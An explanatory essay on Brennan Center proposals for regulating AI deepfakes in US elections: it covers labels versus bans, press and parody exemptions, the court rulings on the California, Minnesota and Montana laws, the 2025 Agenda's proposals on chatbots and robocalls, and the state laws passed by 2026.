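In December 2023, seven weeks after the Brennan Center asked the FEC to regulate deepfake ads, Weiner and Lawrence Norden published *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena*, on what new laws on the subject should contain. The paper addressed four questions for lawmakers: why regulate, what conduct to cover, how to regulate it, and whom to regulate. Many of its answers came from campaign finance law. The election law scholar Rick Hasen (2023) noted on his blog that the paper echoed many recommendations in his own earlier book, *Cheap Speech*.

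### Why regulate

Weiner and Norden put the purpose of an informed electorate first. They drew it from *Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld contribution limits and disclosure rules but struck down limits on campaign spending. The Court wrote that "the ability of the citizenry to make informed choices among candidates" is essential. Governments have long relied on this interest to make advertisers reveal who they are and who funds them. Weiner and Norden thought it would "almost certainly" justify labels on deepfakes in campaign ads.

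*Buckley* supports deepfake laws less firmly than the quotation suggests. The quoted sentence comes from a passage explaining why campaign speech deserves the First Amendment's broadest protection, so opponents of these laws can quote it too. A deepfake label also burdens an advertiser more than a "paid for" disclaimer, because the advertiser must admit that part of the ad is fake. Still, voters who hear a candidate's cloned voice need to know it is fake at least as much as they need to know who paid for the ad.

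The other strong reason was to protect voting itself from false instructions about where, when and how to vote and from fabricated evidence of fraud. Concern about fabricated evidence has grown since 2023. Gardner and Cleland (2026) reported in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that during California's June 2026 primary, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting to support fraud claims. They also wrote that election officials now worry more about fake evidence than about fake candidate ads.

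Weiner and Norden were more hesitant about using deepfake laws to shield candidates and election workers from abuse. Broad rules could deter legitimate criticism, and victims can already sue for defamation, as Georgia poll workers successfully did against Rudy Giuliani, a lawyer for Donald Trump. They had similar doubts about a law to improve political debate in general. Such a law would cover more disinformation, since many of the Russian ads aimed at Americans in 2016 never mentioned a candidate, but courts might not accept better debate as a sufficient reason to restrict speech.

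### What to cover

Weiner and Norden wanted rules for any convincing image, recording or video of an event or statement that never happened, whether or not it was made with AI. In 2020 Joe Biden's campaign used ordinary editing to splice video of Trump so that he seemed to call the coronavirus a hoax. Ordinary editing also made House Speaker Nancy Pelosi sound drunk in a video that spread widely online.

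They also insisted that the laws cover audio. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, fake recordings circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-Western party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote and doubling the price of beer. Facebook's rules on manipulated media didn't cover the recordings because they applied only to video. Šimečka's party narrowly lost, though any effect of the recordings on the result is speculative.

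Weiner and Norden used the federal rules on electioneering communications as a model for deciding which ads a law should cover. Those rules apply only within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. The time limits give advertisers a clear test, because nobody has to decide whether an ad was "really" about the election. Weiner and Norden proposed extending the model to online ads and requiring disclaimers on manipulated content in paid ads by candidates and political committees (PACs), and in anyone's paid ads with an explicit electoral message.

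They also borrowed the press exemption from campaign finance law. Most campaign finance rules do not apply to news stories and editorials. Similarly, a television station should be free to show a deepfake while reporting on it. They recommended another exception for parody and satire.

### Labels, bans and the people they bind

For most manipulated media, Weiner and Norden preferred labels to bans, because courts usually judge disclosure rules by a more forgiving standard.

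But labels can fail because viewers overlook them, people can edit them out, and regulators struggle to check online ads that only small groups of voters see. Some of the fake recordings that circulated before the Slovak election lasted 20 seconds and didn't disclose that AI had made them until 15 seconds in. For these reasons Weiner and Norden supported outright bans on media meant to trick people out of voting, and arguably on fake depictions of election crimes. They also saw a strong case for banning deepfakes of candidates that their opponents distribute. They thought broader bans should apply only for a limited period before an election.

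Most of these duties would fall on campaigns, PACs and others who buy political ads. Online platforms would have narrower duties modeled on the Honest Ads Act, a bill that would make them keep public records of political ads and ensure that the ads carry "paid for" disclaimers. Weiner and Norden wanted those records to show whether an ad used deepfake technology. They were wary of regulating ordinary people who post their political views.

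### Four examples

Suppose that 45 days before a general election, a candidate buys a radio ad that uses a cloned voice to make her rival appear to admit taking bribes. Under the 2023 proposals, the ad would need a label whatever the date because a campaign paid for it, and a legislature could arguably ban it. If the buyer were instead a charity that rarely works on elections, and the ad did not ask for votes, it would need a label 45 days before the election but not 75 days before.

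Weiner and Norden described two state bans. Texas banned only deepfake videos, and only within 30 days of an election, so its format and timing would both put the candidate's radio ad outside the ban. Minnesota's ban also covered audio and applied for 90 days before an election. The ad would violate it if the voice was realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it was real.

A deepfake of an election official announcing the wrong voting date is the easiest kind to justify banning. Weiner and Norden would apply the ban to anyone who spread the clip intending to stop people from voting, whether or not anyone was paid. A voter who shared it in good faith would not be liable. Some critics of deepfake laws also accept a rule like this. Jeff Kosseff, a free speech scholar who welcomed a ruling against one of California's laws, told Ars Technica that the Supreme Court had suggested governments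 might be able to regulate disinformation about the mechanics of voting.

A private user who posts an AI parody of a senator would normally be exempt, both because the post is parody and because it is not a paid ad. Realistic parody is a harder case because some viewers will believe it, but Weiner and Norden's doubts about policing ordinary users would still be a reason not to regulate it.

Adding a synthetic background to a candidate's photo would not require a label either. Weiner and Norden thought such edits ranged from innocent to malicious and that restrictions on them would be harder to defend in court. This distinction is difficult to maintain, because a new background can invent an event by placing a candidate at a rally he never attended. Weiner and Norden also exclude edits to a person's appearance, which seems to leave out attack ads that darkened Barack Obama's skin, one of their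 own examples of manipulation.

### Existing law and the choice of target

Weiner and Norden partly agreed with the objection that new deepfake laws are unnecessary because existing ones already prohibit the worst conduct. They noted that many forms of voter deception were already illegal, and for attacks on individuals they often preferred to make sure that defamation and similar laws accounted for deepfakes. Their case for new rules is stronger for campaign ads, because a fake released just before an election leaves little time to debunk it, let alone sue.

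Gardner and Cleland object to laws that target a technology. If a legislature defines AI narrowly, a liar can switch to another tool, and if it defines AI broadly, the law may cover ordinary photo editing or even autocomplete. They would rather punish narrow kinds of deception. Weiner and Norden had largely avoided this problem because they defined manipulated media by what a reasonable viewer would wrongly believe. They called deepfakes a "threat amplifier" for kinds of deception that already existed. The two pairs still disagree about how much to regulate, since Weiner and Norden wanted labels on a wide range of ads as well as penalties for the worst lies.

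### Free speech and the court rulings

The most serious objection to these laws is constitutional. Weiner and Norden acknowledged that a US government cannot ban even deliberate deception simply because it is deceptive. It must give a separate reason and fit the restriction to that reason. They believed labeling requirements and narrow bans could pass this test.

Federal courts have since ruled on several state laws. California passed two in 2024. AB 2839 restricted deceptive election content for 120 days before an election and allowed satirical deepfakes only if labeled. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such content. Judge John A. Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento struck down both in August 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), he ruled against AB 2655 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from liability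 for their users' posts. He did not decide whether that law also violated the First Amendment.

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez (2025) struck down AB 2839 as unconstitutional. He ruled for challengers including Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr. Reagan", and the satire site The Babylon Bee. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in election integrity but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to pursue it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). He also wrote that the law "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025).

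AB 2839 applied to ordinary social media users and made satirists label their jokes, two faults Weiner and Norden had warned against. A law based on the 2023 paper could avoid both, but it could still be vulnerable to part of the judge's reasoning because it would single out speech about elections and impose special duties on campaigns and PACs. California has appealed. In March 2026 the challengers asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the ruling on AB 2655 on free speech grounds as well as under Section 230, according to the *Kohls v. Bonta* page published by HLLI, which represents Kohls.

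Minnesota's ban has survived for procedural reasons. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit denied a request to suspend it from Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, because she had waited 16 months after it passed to ask (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The social media company X had also sued, and in December 2025 a district judge denied its request for an early ruling because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). Neither decision settled whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

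A Montana case more directly tests the view that labels are easier to defend. The state requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters found the law likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). Her order protects only Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and a PAC whose ads he coordinates (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026). A rule limited to negative ads is more vulnerable than one that treats praise and criticism alike, so the decision does not rule out the labels that Weiner and Norden wanted, but it suggests that their "almost certainly" was too confident.

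### The 2025 Agenda

Weiner was one of five authors of the Brennan Center's next major plan, *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025). It appeared on February 13, 2025, after a judge had temporarily blocked AB 2839 but before the final California rulings, and covered subjects from data privacy to the software that election offices use. It first reviewed the 2024 election, which commentators had expected to be the first "AI election". Campaigns had used misleading deepfakes, and foreign governments had apparently filled copycat news sites with AI-written stories, but Weiner and his coauthors concluded that "the worst-case scenarios did not come to pass". They thought it would be a stretch to say that AI had transformed the election.

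As they expected, its use grew. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads in the 2026 campaign through October 11, with $137 million spent on them, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). AI ads became common, but these figures do not measure how many voters the ads deceived.

For campaign ads, Panditharatne and colleagues kept the 2023 preference for labels and made it more specific. They would require a label if manipulation gave a reasonable viewer a "significantly different understanding" of what had happened. Weiner had recommended nearly the same test to the FCC in 2024. This test handles the photo background better than the 2023 rule because it depends on whether the new background changes the story. Panditharatne and colleagues suggested a short label, such as "This image has been manipulated." They also wanted watermarks,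 which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated files even after people share or alter them, and rules for people whom campaigns pay to spread deepfakes.

Large platforms would have to do more than under the 2023 plan. Besides keeping records of ads, they could have to detect and label deceptive election content themselves. Brennan Center tests in 2026 suggest that detection can be difficult. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of the AI chatbots tested could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Specialized detection tools may do better.

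The Agenda's largest addition to the political advertising rules concerns AI that talks to voters. Campaigns, parties and PACs would have to label interactive chatbots and automated social media accounts that pose as people, including accounts that only "like" a candidate's posts. Panditharatne and colleagues worried that a chatbot might promise voters something the candidate did not support. Bayar (2026) repeated that warning in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, published on the Center's website two days after the midterms. The press quoted Weiner that year on the stalled FEC and the AI industry's political money, while colleagues and guest authors wrote the Center's autumn articles about chatbots.

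The Agenda is more cautious about bans than the 2023 paper. It drops the suggestion that legislatures could ban candidates' deepfakes of their opponents, and recommends only that they "consider" a ban on fake evidence of election crimes. The authors cited the first California decision as a warning against overly broad laws.

They were firmer about voter suppression, proposing to make it illegal, in the 60 days before an election, to knowingly distribute certain manipulated media with the intent to keep people from voting. The ban would cover false depictions of broken voting equipment, blocked polling places, or election workers turning voters away. Voters could sue, and attorneys general would have to correct the false information if election officials could not adequately correct it themselves.

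A clip of a fake official giving the wrong voting date would fall under a separate federal bill, the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, which also applies only in the 60 days before an election. The bill would not cover a clip released 70 days before the election, when people are still making plans to vote. The 2023 paper proposed no time limit for this kind of lie.

Panditharatne and colleagues also wanted to change that bill to cover AI developers. Laws against voter deception usually require proof that the accused knew a statement was false, but someone could build a chatbot to discourage voting without knowing each false claim it would make. Their change would make such a developer liable for intending to suppress votes, even if the developer didn't know about a particular false claim. It would not affect companies whose chatbots simply make mistakes about polling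 hours.

Their last proposals in this area dealt with robocalls, like the 2024 calls that imitated Biden's voice in New Hampshire. Federal rules put few limits on political robocalls to landlines, which older people use disproportionately, and the authors asked Congress to close that gap. For mobile phones, they wanted callers to get voters' specific consent to AI-generated calls. Campaigns can often infer consent if a voter once gave them a phone number.

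### The state laws of 2026

States have mostly required labels on election deepfakes, as the Brennan Center recommended. In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws. Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned some deepfakes even with a label, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Most of the states passed their laws in 2024 or later, after Weiner and Norden's paper, but this is weak evidence of the paper's influence because most bills already focused on disclosure when Weiner and Norden wrote it.

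The state laws differ from the Center's proposals in important details. Some require a disclaimer on any ad with AI-generated content, and others only when that content is deceptive, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Weiner and his co-authors favored the narrower approach, as he had in the FCC comment. Louisiana punishes some missing labels with up to two years in prison, but its law exempts ads about federal candidates.

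Maryland's 2026 law is closer to the Agenda in some respects. It covers media altered with any digital tool, and it requires the state's top election administrator to correct credible reports of false information about voting. Its ban is also broader because it can apply to a deepfake meant to influence how someone votes. But prosecutors must prove actual or intended harm to a voter or a ballot petition, and the law does not define that harm.

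Research gives labels modest support. In the article published by the Kansas Press Association, Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, described a 2025 study of 7,579 Americans. People who saw warning labels on misleading AI images were less likely to believe the claims, but labels that said only that AI had made an image did little to change people's willingness to share it. In another study, people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI. These findings are a reason to prefer the Agenda's term "manipulated," which warns viewers about deception, to "AI-generated," which can cast doubt on accurate material. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 164 AI ads, and about seven in ten carried no AI disclosure, though the law may not have required one for some of them.
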